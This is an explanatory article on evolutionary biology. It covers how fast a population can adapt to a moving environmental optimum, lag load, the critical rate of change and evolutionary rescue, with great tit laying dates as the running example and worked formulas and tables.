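# Rates of environmental change, limits of adaptation and evolutionary rescue

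## Environmental change, selection and adaptation: the basic quantities

When the environment changes, natural selection can shift the traits of an animal or plant population to match, but only at a limited speed. Above a critical rate of change, the population falls so far behind that births no longer make up for deaths, and it dies out. Sometimes a shrinking population recovers because better-suited variants spread through it in time, which biologists call evolutionary rescue. The theory of both the critical rate and evolutionary rescue rests on a few quantities from population genetics. Most of these are easiest to understand through one small woodland bird, for which biologists have measured nearly all of them.

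### A bird and its caterpillars

The great tit (*Parus major*) feeds its chicks largely on caterpillars, which are abundant for only a short spell each spring. A female that lays too early or too late has to feed her chicks when caterpillars are scarce. Biologists have followed two populations for decades, one in Wytham Woods near Oxford and one in the Hoge Veluwe National Park in the Netherlands. The birds use nest boxes, and the researchers ring parents and chicks, so they know when each female laid and which of her young came back to breed.

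The trait here is the laying date, the day a female lays her first egg of the season. The optimum is the trait value with the highest fitness in the current environment. Ramakers, Gienapp and Visser (2018), in *Phenological mismatch drives selection on elevation, but not on slope*, place it 33 days before the caterpillar peak, which allows for nine or ten eggs at one a day, twelve or thirteen days of incubation, and another nine to eleven days until the chicks need the most food. If the caterpillars peak on 25 May, the best day to start laying is 22 April. If a warm spring makes the caterpillars peak a week earlier, the optimum also moves a week earlier, whether or not the birds lay earlier. The lag, *L*, is the distance between the population's mean laying date and the optimum.

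Fitness means, roughly, the number of offspring that survive to breed. Vedder, Bouwhuis and Sheldon (2013), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity*, took 8,646 laying dates from 51 years at Wytham, sorted them by their distance from each year's average, and counted how many young per brood later bred in the wood. They fitted a bell curve to the counts. Selection of this shape, which favours a middle value and penalises both extremes, is called stabilising selection. The curve's width (its standard deviation) is 11.62 days, so a female 11.62 days away from the top leaves about 61% as many breeding young as a female at the top. Within a single year the females' own dates spread less widely, with a standard deviation of 5.39 days. The models combine the two by adding their squares:

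$$V = 11.62^2 + 5.39^2 \approx 164 \text{ days}^2$$

This is the width of selection, *V*. A large *V* means weak selection, because a bird far from the optimum loses little fitness.

Only part of the variation among females passes to their offspring. In the Hoge Veluwe, for instance, young females lay almost two days later than older ones, but their daughters don't inherit this effect of age. The part that offspring inherit, which allows a population to respond to selection, is the additive genetic variance, σg². Vedder and colleagues estimated it at 2.62 days² for Wytham. Dividing by the total variance within a year (5.39², or about 29) gives the heritability, *h*², of about 0.09.

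That number is less certain than it looks. Vedder and colleagues trace their variance to an estimate with a heritability of 0.03, which is probably so low because the total variance includes differences between years. The review *Climate change and timing of avian breeding and migration* gives heritabilities for laying date of 0.159 in the great tit, 0.192 in the collared flycatcher and 0.145 in the common gull. Vedder and colleagues suspect that many such estimates are too high, since related birds often share surroundings as well as genes. By any of these estimates, most of the variation in laying date cannot contribute to an evolutionary response to selection.

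Generation time is used to convert yearly rates of environmental change into rates per generation, the unit in which evolution proceeds. For great tits at Wytham, it is 1.81 years, the average age of a breeding female. An optimum that moves a quarter of a day per year therefore moves less than half a day per great tit generation, but two and a half days per generation for a bird with a ten-year generation time.

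### The response to selection

How far does the mean laying date shift in one generation? The change in the mean equals the additive genetic variance times the selection gradient:

$$\Delta \bar z = \sigma_g^2\,\beta, \qquad \beta = \frac{d \ln \bar W}{d \bar z}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the population's mean trait and $\bar W$ its mean fitness. The selection gradient β measures how steeply the logarithm of mean fitness climbs as the mean trait moves. With a bell-shaped fitness curve and a bell-shaped spread of laying dates, the logarithm of mean fitness takes a simple form:

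$$\ln \bar W = r_{max} - \frac{L^2}{2V}$$

The maximum growth rate, *r*max, is the log growth rate per generation of a population whose mean is at the optimum. The term $L^2/2V$ is the lag load, the growth that the population loses by being off the optimum. The slope of this expression gives a selection gradient of *L*/*V* toward the optimum, so selection is stronger the further the population is from the optimum.

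Suppose the Wytham birds lay five days too late on average. The gradient is 5/164, or about 0.03 per day, and the response is 2.62 × 0.03, or about 0.08 days (two hours) per generation. The breeder's equation, $R = h^2 S$, gives the same answer. Here *S* is the difference between the mean laying date of all the birds and the mean of those that reproduce, with each parent weighted by its number of surviving young. With *S* = 0.89 days and $h^2$ = 0.09, the response is again 0.08 days. Both calculations overestimate the response, because males carry genes for laying date but lay no eggs, so selection acts on only half the parents. Ramakers and colleagues halve the response in their model for this reason.

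Biologists compare changes in laying date, beak length and body weight by dividing each change by the trait's standard deviation. One haldane is a change of one phenotypic standard deviation per generation, or 5.39 days per generation for laying date in the Wytham tits. The two-hour response is about 0.015 haldanes, but the actual change has been much faster. López-Idiáquez, Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Phenological plasticity enables thermal homeostasis in a wild bird population*, found that the mean laying date advanced by 0.28 days a year between 1965 and 2023, or about 0.09 haldanes. A rate in haldanes includes change from any cause, and here the main cause is not genetic evolution.

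### Absolute and relative fitness

The maximum growth rate *r*max appears in the formula for mean fitness but not in the selection gradient. If every bird had half as many surviving young, the gradient would not change, but a growing population may start to collapse. This is because evolution depends on relative fitness, how well one variant does compared with the others, whereas population growth depends on absolute fitness, the average number of surviving offspring per individual, which must be at least 1 for the population to hold its size.

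Two invented cases show how much these can differ. Each starts with 1,000 birds, 900 of a late-laying type and 100 of an early-laying type, and each type breeds true. In the mild case, a late bird leaves 1.0 surviving offspring and an early bird 1.2. In the harsh case, a late bird leaves 0.2 and an early bird 0.8.

| Generation | Mild: birds | Mild: early type | Harsh: birds | Harsh: early type |
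|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 1,020 | 12% | 260 | 31% |
| 2 | 1,044 | 14% | 100 | 64% |
| 3 | 1,073 | 16% | 58 | 88% |

By the third generation the harsh population has almost finished adapting, but it has lost 94% of its members. Fully adapting would not stop the decline, because even birds of the early type leave only 0.8 offspring each, too few to replace themselves. If they had left 1.1, the population would eventually have started to grow.

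Darwin's finches experienced something close to the harsh case during a drought. Mean beak size rose by 0.66 standard deviations and 85% of the population died (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013, *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*). Judged by beak size alone, this would have looked like highly successful adaptation.

The Dutch great tits show the reverse, strong selection with no visible reduction in numbers. Reed (2013), in *Population Growth in a Wild Bird Is Buffered Against Phenological Mismatch*, analysed almost four decades of records, during which late springs warmed by 3.7°C. The caterpillar season advanced more than the birds' breeding did, and the later the birds were relative to the food, the more strongly selection favoured early layers. Stabilising selection had turned into directional selection, which shifts the mean in one direction. Yet population growth was no lower in years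 when the mismatch was large.

Reed gives two reasons. The first is that the food peak is narrower than the spread of laying dates, so some females miss it every year, and when the population as a whole is late, its earliest females do well. The second, more general reason is that although fewer chicks fledge in a badly timed year, those that do face less competition and survive better, so about as many birds join the breeding population as before. But in simulations that let the mismatch keep growing for a century without any evolution, numbers still declined gradually, and they declined much faster once crowding no longer affected survival.

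The result does not carry over to every wood either. At Wytham, according to unpublished data that Vedder and colleagues mention, the match with the food peak explains about 13% of annual population growth. By the formula above, a five-day lag there produces a lag load of 0.076, or 7% fewer surviving offspring per generation. The maximum growth rate is 0.49 a year, or about 0.89 per generation, which is enough for an uncrowded and well-timed population to more than double each generation. The population should therefore be well able to survive a five-day lag.

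A population also suffers a smaller loss of fitness even when its mean is exactly right, because most individuals are still a little early or a little late. Biologists call this loss the standing load. It grows with the variance of the trait, so the genetic variation that speeds up adaptation also adds to the load.

### How environments change, and how populations respond

Theorists mostly work with three patterns of change. In a single jump, the optimum moves once and then stays there, as when a species arrives in a new region or its habitat suddenly degrades. The population then has a fixed distance to cover, and selection weakens as the population nears the optimum.

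Under a steady trend, by the time a population reaches the optimum's earlier position, the optimum has moved further. The caterpillar peak at Wytham has come about 0.27 days earlier each year since 1965, some 16 days in all. This is a rate of environmental change, *k*, of about 0.49 days per generation.

Random fluctuation comes on top of either. In 1991 a late frost killed the fresh oak leaves in the Hoge Veluwe, and the caterpillars peaked exceptionally late. The optimum there has also become more variable, with its year-to-year standard deviation rising from about 5 days in 1973–1987 to about 8 days in 2002–2016. If deviations are uncorrelated from one year to the next, evolving in response to them lowers fitness, because the offspring inherit an adjustment to conditions that have passed. Fluctuations in which similar years follow one another are more like a short trend, and a population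 with enough genetic variation can track them.

A population can respond to environmental change by moving. As the climate has warmed, many species have stayed in roughly the same conditions by shifting towards the poles, up mountains or into deeper water.

A population can also respond through plasticity, a change in an individual's trait in response to its environment without any genetic change. An individual female at Wytham lays about 5 days earlier for each extra degree of spring warmth. The caterpillars advance by 5.3 days per degree, so she almost keeps pace with them. Plasticity accounts for most of the advance in laying date since 1965. López-Idiáquez and colleagues found that, although the local spring warmed by almost 2°C, the temperatures at which the birds lay, incubate and feed their chicks have hardly changed. In effect, the birds have tracked these temperatures by breeding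 earlier instead of moving somewhere cooler.

Plasticity can track an optimum only as well as its cue predicts that optimum. The Dutch birds time their laying by temperatures from mid-March to about 20 April, but the caterpillars respond to temperature until mid-May. A warm spell after the eggs are laid speeds up the caterpillars' development but comes too late to change the laying date. For a given early-spring temperature, the optimal laying date in the Hoge Veluwe was nearly 8 days earlier in 1988–2001 than in 1973–1987.

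Only genetic change can permanently close a gap of that kind, and the response formula predicts small changes. Ramakers and colleagues predicted that selection would bring the birds' laying dates forward by about 2.3 days by 2016, with an uncertainty range of roughly half a day to four days. The observed dates showed no clear shift once the effect of temperature was removed. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, write that an abrupt change is usually followed by a plastic response within the first generation or so, then by slower genetic change over later generations. Plasticity can also shift a trait in the wrong direction and make the initial decline worse.

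### Where the question came from

Kopp and Matuszewski credit John Maynard Smith with the concept of lag load. Models that linked it directly to extinction became more common in the 1990s, as concern about climate change grew. In a 1993 book on global change, Michael Lynch and Russell Lande published a model in which the optimum moves at a constant speed. In 1995, Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt modeled a single jump in the optimum to study when natural selection saves a population from extinction. Chevin and Bridle credit them with the term "evolutionary rescue".

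In the same year and journal, Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended the moving-optimum model to small populations and to environments that fluctuate around the trend. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) report in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* that Bürger and Lynch concluded a typical population can keep up with change of at most about 10% of a standard deviation per generation, and speculated that the true limit might be as low as 1%. For the Wytham tits, 10% is about half a day per generation, close to the rate at which the timing of their caterpillars has shifted since 1965.

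## The lag behind a moving optimum and the critical rate of change

Bürger and Lynch's figure of 10% of a standard deviation per generation comes from a model in which the optimum moves by the same amount, *k*, every generation and the population tracks it by genetic change alone. A short calculation shows how far behind the optimum the population eventually settles, and whether it can still replace itself at that distance.

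### How the lag settles

Selection moves the mean trait towards the optimum by σg²*L*/*V* per generation, the additive genetic variance times the selection gradient. In the same generation the optimum moves away by *k*. The next generation's lag is therefore

$$L_{t+1} = L_t + k - \frac{\sigma_g^2}{V}\,L_t$$

Suppose the population starts exactly at the optimum. With no lag there is no directional selection, so the mean stays where it is while the optimum moves off, and at first the lag grows by almost the whole of *k* each generation. But the selection gradient steepens as the lag grows, so the mean moves faster. Eventually it also moves by *k* per generation, and the lag stops growing:

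$$\frac{\sigma_g^2 L}{V} = k \quad\Rightarrow\quad L = \frac{kV}{\sigma_g^2}$$

The mean phenotype never catches up with the optimum, because if the lag shrank, selection would weaken, the mean would evolve more slowly, and the lag would grow back to the same value.

In a hypothetical population, a trait measured in phenotypic standard deviations has an additive genetic variance of 0.4, and the width of selection is 25. The maximum growth rate is 0.5, so a population at the optimum leaves 1.65 surviving offspring per individual. The optimum moves by 0.04 per generation. The response to selection closes 0.4/25, or 1.6%, of the lag each generation, so the lag stops growing at 2.5 standard deviations, where 1.6% of it equals 0.04.

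It takes a long time to get there:

| Generation | Optimum | Mean trait | Lag | Movement of the mean per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.006 |
| 62 | 2.48 | 0.90 | 1.58 | 0.025 |
| 125 | 5.00 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 0.035 |
| 200 | 8.00 | 5.60 | 2.40 | 0.038 |

The lag after *t* generations is

$$L_t = \frac{kV}{\sigma_g^2}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{\sigma_g^2}{V}\right)^{t}\right]$$

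so the ratio *V*/σg² sets the time scale. Here it is 62.5 generations, after which the lag has reached about 63% of its final size. The great tits at Wytham happen to have almost the same ratio, 164/2.62, or about 63 generations. At 1.81 years per generation that is more than a century, so six decades of warming are too short for any lag in their laying dates to have settled.

Lynch, Gabriel and Wood (1991), in *Adaptive and demographic responses of plankton populations to environmental change*, derived the same gradual approach to a steady lag for plankton that reproduce asexually. They were concerned with pollution and global warming, and were already looking for the rate of environmental change beyond which such a population must die out.

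### The critical rate

A lag of *L* costs the population *L*²/2*V* of its growth rate. Putting in the steady lag gives the growth rate under a steady trend:

$$r = r_{max} - \frac{L^2}{2V} = r_{max} - \frac{k^2 V}{2\sigma_g^4}$$

The population just replaces itself when *r* is zero. That happens at a lag of

$$L_c = \sqrt{2\,r_{max}V}$$

which is 5 in the example. Genetic variance does not appear in this expression. How far behind a population can be and still hold its size depends only on how well it reproduces and how fast fitness falls away from the optimum. Genetic variance determines how fast the mean moves when it is that far behind. Multiplying *L*c by σg²/*V* gives the critical rate:

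$$k_c = \sigma_g^2\sqrt{\frac{2\,r_{max}}{V}}$$

For the example, *k*c is 0.4 × √(1/25), or 0.08. The table shows the steady state at several speeds.

| Rate of change, *k* | Steady lag | Lag load | Growth rate | Surviving offspring per individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.25 | 0.031 | 0.469 | 1.60 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 1.45 |
| 0.06 | 3.75 | 0.281 | 0.219 | 1.24 |
| 0.08 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
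| 0.10 | 6.25 | 0.781 | −0.281 | 0.75 |

Published versions of this formula differ in whether they include a 2 under the root. Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, write it as $\sigma_g^2\sqrt{2 \ln b / V}$, in the symbols used here, and credit it to Lynch and Lande's 1993 chapter and Bürger and Lynch's 1995 paper. Their *b* is the number of offspring per individual before selection, so ln *b* is the maximum growth rate without the small deduction for the standing load. Murray, Wright and Araya-Ajoy (2023), in *Evolutionary rescue from climate change*, also include the 2, but Pagel and colleagues omit it.

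The formula needs the 2, which comes from the 2 in the lag load. Omitting it makes every critical rate too low by a factor of √2, so the example would give 0.057 instead of 0.08. Pagel and colleagues estimate that wild populations can sustain a change of only 2–4% of a standard deviation per generation. Their estimate rests mainly on simulations that don't use the formula, but they compare it with a theoretical value that does.

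Bürger and Krall call the formula "deceptively simple" because it takes the genetic variance as given. But the variance depends on mutation, the strength of selection and population size, and it can change once the optimum starts to move. The formula also assumes a single trait, a perfectly steady trend and no plasticity.

The critical rate is also a less strict boundary between persistence and extinction than the algebra suggests. *Predicting patterns of long-term adaptation and extinction with population genetics* (2016) points out that any finite population in Bürger and Lynch's model eventually dies out through chance variation in births and deaths, whether or not the environment changes. Above the critical rate, it dies out much sooner.

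### Why growth gives little warning

The lag grows in proportion to the rate of change, but the load grows with the square of that rate. At half the critical rate, the example population has lost only a quarter of its maximum growth rate. Increasing the rate of change from 0.04 to 0.08 reduces growth by three times as much as increasing it from 0 to 0.04.

At a rate of 0.04, this population would have 1.45 surviving offspring per individual, compared with 1.65 in a constant environment. Detecting that difference in a real population, whose size fluctuates from year to year, would take a long record. Yet the environment would already be changing at half the critical rate, and doubling the speed of change would reduce the population's growth to zero.

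A population with twice the maximum growth rate, *r*max, has a critical rate only 41% higher, because the critical rate is proportional to the square root of *r*max. Doubling the genetic variance would double the critical rate.

### A steady trait in a shrinking population

If the optimum moves at 0.10 per generation, a quarter faster than the critical rate, and genetic variance stays constant, the lag still settles, this time at 6.25. The mean trait then moves as fast as the optimum, but the population shrinks by a quarter every generation. Someone who plotted only the trait would see a straight line and might conclude that the population was adapting successfully.

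Lynch and colleagues plotted a case very close to the threshold, with a maximum growth rate of 0.5, a fitness curve 5 units wide and an optimum that moves by 0.01 units per unit of time. The mean trait first falls behind the optimum and then moves at the same rate. Meanwhile, the growth rate gradually falls from near its maximum to just below zero, and the population declines to extinction while its trait is still moving steadily. The lag is harder to measure in the field because, as Pagel and colleagues note, biologists seldom know where the optimum is.

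Population counts may not reveal the danger for a long time either. A population that starts at the optimum keeps growing, or stays at the limit set by food and space, until its lag reaches *L*c. The formula for the lag gives the length of this delay:

$$t_1 \approx \frac{V}{\sigma_g^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-k_c/k}$$

At a rate of 0.10 the delay is about 100 generations, and at 0.16, twice the critical rate, it is still 43. Bürger and Krall divide extinction above the critical rate into two phases, this delay and then a decline that is typically much shorter.

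A population that starts to decline while the optimum keeps moving does not recover, whereas after a single jump in the optimum it can shrink for a while, adapt, and grow again. Kopp and Matuszewski conclude that a population facing gradual change has to keep its growth rate positive at all times, because it cannot catch up once it has fallen too far behind.

### Extinction with variation to spare

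In the model, such a population still has genetic variation when it dies out. The additive genetic variance in the example is 0.4 at every rate of change, including the rates at which the population disappears, and the mean evolves fastest at those rates.

Another possible explanation goes back to J. B. S. Haldane, who in 1957 calculated how many individuals must die for selection to replace one genetic variant with another. If too many replacements happen at once, more individuals die than the population can make up for by reproducing. *Predicting patterns of long-term adaptation and extinction with population genetics* describes such arguments as attempts to find a limit to the rate of adaptation, but that do not directly predict extinction risk.

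Kopp and Matuszewski reject both explanations for the moving-optimum model, except that variation does run short in the last stages of a collapse. They write that the population dies out because all its individuals have low fitness, including the better-adapted ones. In the example, the average individual leaves one surviving offspring at the critical lag of 5. An individual two standard deviations ahead of the average, better adapted than about 97% of the population, leaves 1.4. An individual at the optimum would leave 1.68, but even in a population of 1,000, the one furthest ahead will usually be nearly two standard deviations short of the optimum.

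"Low fitness" is therefore relative, since at the critical rate the leading individuals still more than replace themselves. But there are few of them, and they pass on only part of their lead. With a heritability of 0.4, two parents who are both two standard deviations ahead have offspring that are on average 0.8 standard deviations ahead. Selection among individuals still works, and is stronger than at slower rates of change, but it acts on a population in which no one is well suited to current conditions.

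### Why intermediate selection allows the fastest change

In the formula, weaker selection (larger *V*) lowers the critical rate, even though a population away from its optimum then loses less fitness. If *V* rises from 25 to 100 and nothing else changes, the critical rate falls from 0.08 to 0.04.

This happens because the mean moves only as fast as the selection gradient makes it move. To follow an optimum that moves at 0.04 per generation with a genetic variance of 0.4, the population needs a gradient of 0.1, whatever the shape of the fitness curve. On the curve with *V* = 25, the gradient reaches 0.1 at 2.5 units from the optimum, where the load is 0.125. On the flatter curve with *V* = 100, it reaches 0.1 only at 10 units, where the load is 0.5. Each unit of lag reduces fitness less on the flatter curve, but the lag is so much larger that the total load is higher. Kopp and Matuszewski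 call this a "slippery slope".

Very strong selection causes a different problem, because a narrower fitness curve increases the standing load from variation among individuals and so lowers *r*max. In every case in the next table, the genetic variance is 0.4, the trait's standard deviation is 1, and an individual at the optimum leaves 1.68 offspring.

| Width of selection, *V* | Maximum growth rate | Critical lag | Critical rate |
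|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 1.4 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.1 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 10.2 | 0.04 |

The critical rate is highest when *V* is just under 3, which is strong selection by most standards. At a *V* of 1.5, the population would shrink even in a constant environment.

This calculation leaves out the effect of selection on genetic variance. Strong selection removes variants that would be useful later, while weak selection lets them accumulate. Bürger and Krall included this effect by simulating every gene in populations of up to 64 breeding adults, with an optimum moving at 0.055 per generation. The populations still lasted longest under intermediate selection, when the fitness curve was about 2 units wide, where one unit is the standard deviation of the non-genetic part of the trait.

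This does not hold under every assumption. In Lynch and colleagues' model of asexual populations, the genetic variance at the balance between mutation and selection is proportional to the width of the fitness curve. The extra variance under weak selection exactly cancels the extra lag, so the critical rate depends only on mutation and the maximum growth rate. Kopp and Matuszewski note that with some models of genetic variance, the critical rate rises as selection gets weaker. Whether weak selection is dangerous therefore depends on how much extra variation a population has built up under it before the environment starts to change.

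### The rule of 0.1 haldanes

Dividing the critical rate by the trait's phenotypic standard deviation converts it to haldanes. The example population, whose standard deviation is 1, has a limit of 0.08 haldanes. Bürger and Lynch did the same calculation with parameter values that seemed realistic and arrived at their rule of thumb that the limit is around 0.1 haldanes or less. For instance, Bürger and Krall's simulations used two offspring per individual and a fitness curve three units wide. With a genetic variance of 0.3, those values give a critical rate of 0.11 units, or about 0.1 phenotypic standard deviations.

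The critical rate depends on each of these inputs. The measurements from Wytham give a rate of 0.27 days per generation, or 0.05 haldanes. Murray and colleagues use a genetic variance of 5.96 days² for great tits, more than twice the 2.62 estimated for Wytham, which would raise the limit to 0.62 days per generation. They also halve the response to selection because only females lay eggs, which lowers the two limits to 0.14 and 0.31 days. If these halved figures are roughly right, genetic change alone could not have kept up with the caterpillars, whose peak has moved by about 0.49 days per generation.

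Because species differ, they do not all start to die out at the same rate of environmental change. In *Relating Rates of Global Change, Evolutionary Adaptation, and Extinction*, Rothman and Petrovskii assume that each species goes extinct when it adapts too slowly, and derive an S-shaped relationship between the rate of environmental change and the share of species lost. They report that extinctions in the fossil record follow such a curve when plotted against the rate of change in the global carbon cycle.

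Biologists have nevertheless been drawn to 0.1 haldanes as a warning threshold for changes they observe in the wild. In a 2012 book chapter on evolutionary rescue, Barrett and Hendry called this use "tempting" but advised against it. As Kopp and Matuszewski quote them, theoretical critical rates depend on "many unrealistic assumptions", such as a population that persists forever under constant environmental change, and the real limits "could be very different" over the periods that matter to conservation.

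Kopp and Matuszewski agree that a universal limit of 0.1 can only be a rule of thumb, and that some causes of extinction in Bürger and Lynch's model, such as random swings in genetic variance, matter mainly in the very long run. But they deny that the critical rate depends on the assumption of endless change. In their view, it is the fastest a population can evolve at a given moment without shrinking.

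The mean moves by σg²*L*/*V* in each generation, whether or not the lag has reached a steady value. The population holds its size only if *L* is no greater than *L*c. So whenever the mean evolves faster than *k*c, the population is shrinking.

Barrett and Hendry's warning is still correct for the speed of the environment. If the example population starts at the optimum, the environment can change at 0.14 per generation, nearly twice the critical rate, for 50 generations before the population begins to shrink. The lag grows during that time because the mean is moving more slowly than the optimum. By the fiftieth generation the mean is moving at 0.08, the critical rate. Comparing the forecast speed of the environment with *k*c in a 50-generation conservation plan could therefore badly underestimate what the population will survive. Comparing *k*c with the speed of genetic change in the trait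 would avoid this error.

Kopp and Matuszewski calculated how much the critical rate of change rises if a population is allowed to shrink for a while, provided it still has at least 50 members after 50 generations. The rate typically rose by around 30% in large populations and hardly at all in small ones.

The gain is modest because the load grows with the square of the rate of change. In a rough calculation with the example, assuming that the lag has already settled, a population of one million can shrink by 18% per generation for 50 generations and still have 50 members. Accepting that loss raises the tolerable rate from 0.08 to only about 0.095. If the population starts with 1,000 members, the tolerable rate rises by only 6%.

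When biologists observe a trait changing at well over 0.1 haldanes, Kopp and Matuszewski suspect either that the population is declining, as Darwin's finches were in the drought, or that part of the change is plastic. A single gene with a large effect can also speed up evolution briefly. Philip Gingerich argued in 2009 that rates of 0.1 to 0.3 haldanes are common in nature, but Kopp and Matuszewski object that his extrapolation to a single generation is sensitive to measurement error when the true rates are small.

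Measurement error makes the rule hard to use on real animals. According to Kopp and Matuszewski, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two samples takes almost 800 individuals in each, and even then the test will miss it half the time. Two samples of 100 from the same unchanged population will differ by an average of 0.11 standard deviations by chance.

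## What raises or lowers the critical rate

The formula for the critical rate, $\sigma_g^2\sqrt{2r_{max}/V}$, applies to a large population with one trait, a fixed genetic variance and no plasticity, whose optimum moves by the same amount every generation. Real populations depart from these conditions in several ways at once, and the effects on the critical rate range from a few per cent to a factor of ten or more. This section compares these effects using the example population from the previous section (genetic variance 0.4, width of selection 25, maximum growth rate 0.5, critical rate 0.08).

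### Genetic variance that grows or shrinks

While the optimum stands still, variants that push the trait far to one side stay rare because selection acts against them. When the optimum moves to that side, these variants become useful and spread. Their spread raises the genetic variance, because a variant adds most to it when about half the population's copies of the gene carry it. In Reinhard Bürger's simulations, as Kopp and Matuszewski report them, the variance rose up to fourfold in populations with an effective size above 5,000. The effective size is the number of breeders in an idealised population that would lose variation by chance at the same rate. Below an effective size of 200 to 300, selection hardly changed the variance.

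A fourfold rise in the variance would lift the example's critical rate from 0.08 to 0.32, but the rise has to come early enough. If the optimum moves at 0.16 per generation, the population starts to shrink after 43 generations, so the variance has to double before then. Kopp and Matuszewski warn that the increase may come too late under strong environmental change.

In small populations, chance removes variation about as fast as mutation supplies it. This caps the genetic variance at roughly twice the new variance per generation times the effective size. If mutation adds 0.001 per generation, a population needs an effective size of 200 to maintain the example's variance of 0.4. At an effective size of 50, the cap is 0.1, and the critical rate would eventually fall to 0.02. A population that falls behind and shrinks also loses the variation it needs to keep adapting, which is one reason extinction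 tends to follow quickly once decline begins.

Immigrants can bring in new variation, but they also bring genes suited to conditions elsewhere. In the models that Kopp and Matuszewski review, the critical rate is highest when individuals disperse at an intermediate rate. Competing species usually lower the critical rate because they keep the population small, although a competitor can also push a population towards its new optimum.

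### Traits that evolve together

Many genes affect more than one trait. Imagine a plant for which warming favours earlier flowering, while the best height stays the same. Many of the genes that advance flowering also make the plant shorter. Each trait has a genetic variance of 0.4 and a width of selection of 25, and the genetic correlation between earliness and shortness is 0.75. Without the correlation, the critical rate would be 0.08 in every direction. With it, the limit depends on where the optimum is going:

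| What the environment favours | Genetic variance in that direction | Critical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and shorter plants | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Earlier plants of the same height | 0.4 | 0.028 |
| Earlier and taller plants | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The plants vary a great deal along the line from late and tall to early and short, which biologists call the genetic line of least resistance. The population can easily follow an optimum that moves along this line. Few plants are both early and tall, so the population soon falls behind an optimum that moves in that direction.

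The middle row is less obvious, because flowering time has as much genetic variance there as it would without the correlation. Suppose the best flowering time gets earlier by 0.02 standard deviations per generation. Selection for early flowering also makes the plants shorter than their best height. The shorter they get, the more strongly selection favours taller plants, until the two effects on height cancel. By then the plants are 2.1 standard deviations too short, and they stay that way while the optimum keeps moving. Selection for height also acts against the genes for early flowering, so flowering time lags its optimum by 2.9 standard deviations instead of 1.25.

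Adam Jones and colleagues called this the flying-kite effect. A kite pulled by a runner climbs for a while and then follows at a constant height. The plants' height likewise moves away from its optimum and then stays a constant distance from it. A biologist who saw that the plants were all too short might look for a change in the conditions that affect height and find none.

Researchers disagree about how often such correlations matter in nature. Kopp and Matuszewski cite a review which found that genetic variation is usually concentrated in far fewer directions than there are traits, so many populations may have little variation in the direction they need to evolve. They also describe an analysis by Agrawal and Stinchcombe, who used measured correlations to calculate how fast each population would adapt without them. Removing the correlations sometimes sped up adaptation, sometimes slowed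 it, and often made little difference. These results don't establish how much correlations matter for any one population, because that depends on the direction in which its environment moves. In the plant example, when the optimum moves in a direction halfway between the best and the worst, the limit is close to that for the worst direction.

The correlated traits can also belong to different stages of life. Marshall, Burgess and Connallon (2016), in *Global change, life‐history complexity and the potential for evolutionary rescue*, modelled marine animals whose larvae drift in the water and whose adults live on the sea floor. Surface waters are warming faster than deep ones, and larvae generally tolerate stress less well, so the two stages may need to adapt in different ways. In the sea squirt *Ciona intestinalis*, evolving better survival in one stage reduces survival in others. The model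 predicts that a more complex life cycle generally lowers the rate of change a species can tolerate, although a genetic correlation between stages helps if both need to change in the same direction.

A trait may also depend on another individual's genes. A male bird can affect when his mate lays, for instance by feeding her or defending a territory early. Murray and colleagues calculated from published estimates that female great tits and song sparrows lay earlier in response to earlier males, while female common gulls lay later. If warming favours earlier males as well as earlier laying, male evolution would raise the critical rate in the first two species and lower it in the gull. The size of the effect depends on how quickly the best timing shifts for each sex, which biologists have rarely measured.

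### Uneven change

The optimum may fluctuate randomly around its trend from one generation to the next. The example population closes only 1.6% of its lag per generation, so it can't follow these fluctuations, and each one changes the lag by almost its full size. Because the lag load depends on the square of the lag, a fluctuation that increases the lag raises the load more than an equal one in the opposite direction lowers it. On average, the fluctuations increase the load by their variance divided by 2*V*.

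If the jumps have a standard deviation of 2 units, they lower the growth rate by 4/50, or 0.08, and the critical rate falls only from 0.08 to 0.073. With a standard deviation of 4 units, they lower the growth rate by 0.32, and the critical rate falls to 0.048. With a standard deviation of 5 units, they reduce the growth rate to zero, and the population cannot persist even without a trend.

Environmental change may speed up or slow down. *Avoiding extinction under nonlinear environmental change* (Greenspoon and Spencer, 2021) compared steady, accelerating and decelerating change with the same average rate. Accelerating and decelerating change both made extinction more likely than steady change did, unless the species had strong plasticity or plenty of useful genetic variation. In the example, if the rate of change rises from 0.02 to 0.10 per generation, the average is 0.06, which is below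 the critical rate, but the final rate is well above it.

### How plasticity multiplies the limit

Plasticity can raise the critical rate far more than a realistic increase in genetic variance. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, added it to the moving-optimum model. Suppose each degree of warming moves the optimum by *B* units, and each individual responds by shifting its own trait by *b* units. Plasticity then supplies a fraction *p* = *b*/*B* of the required change, and genetic evolution has to supply only the rest, (1 − *p*)*k* per generation. The lag settles at a correspondingly smaller value:

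$$L = \frac{(1-p)\,kV}{\sigma_g^2}$$

The largest lag at which the population can replace itself is still $\sqrt{2r_{max}V}$, so the critical rate becomes

$$k_c = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{1-p}\sqrt{\frac{2\,r_{max}}{V}}$$

If plasticity supplies 80% of the required change, the population can follow an optimum that moves five times as fast, or twenty times as fast if it supplies 95%. For the example population, the limit rises from 0.08 standard deviations per generation to 0.40 and 1.6, respectively.

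At the critical rate of 0.40, plasticity moves the trait by 0.32 per generation and genetic change moves it by 0.08, the same as without plasticity. Someone who measured only the trait would record 0.4 haldanes, four times the rule-of-thumb limit, in a population that is holding its size. When the environment changes more slowly, plasticity slows genetic evolution because it reduces the lag and so weakens selection.

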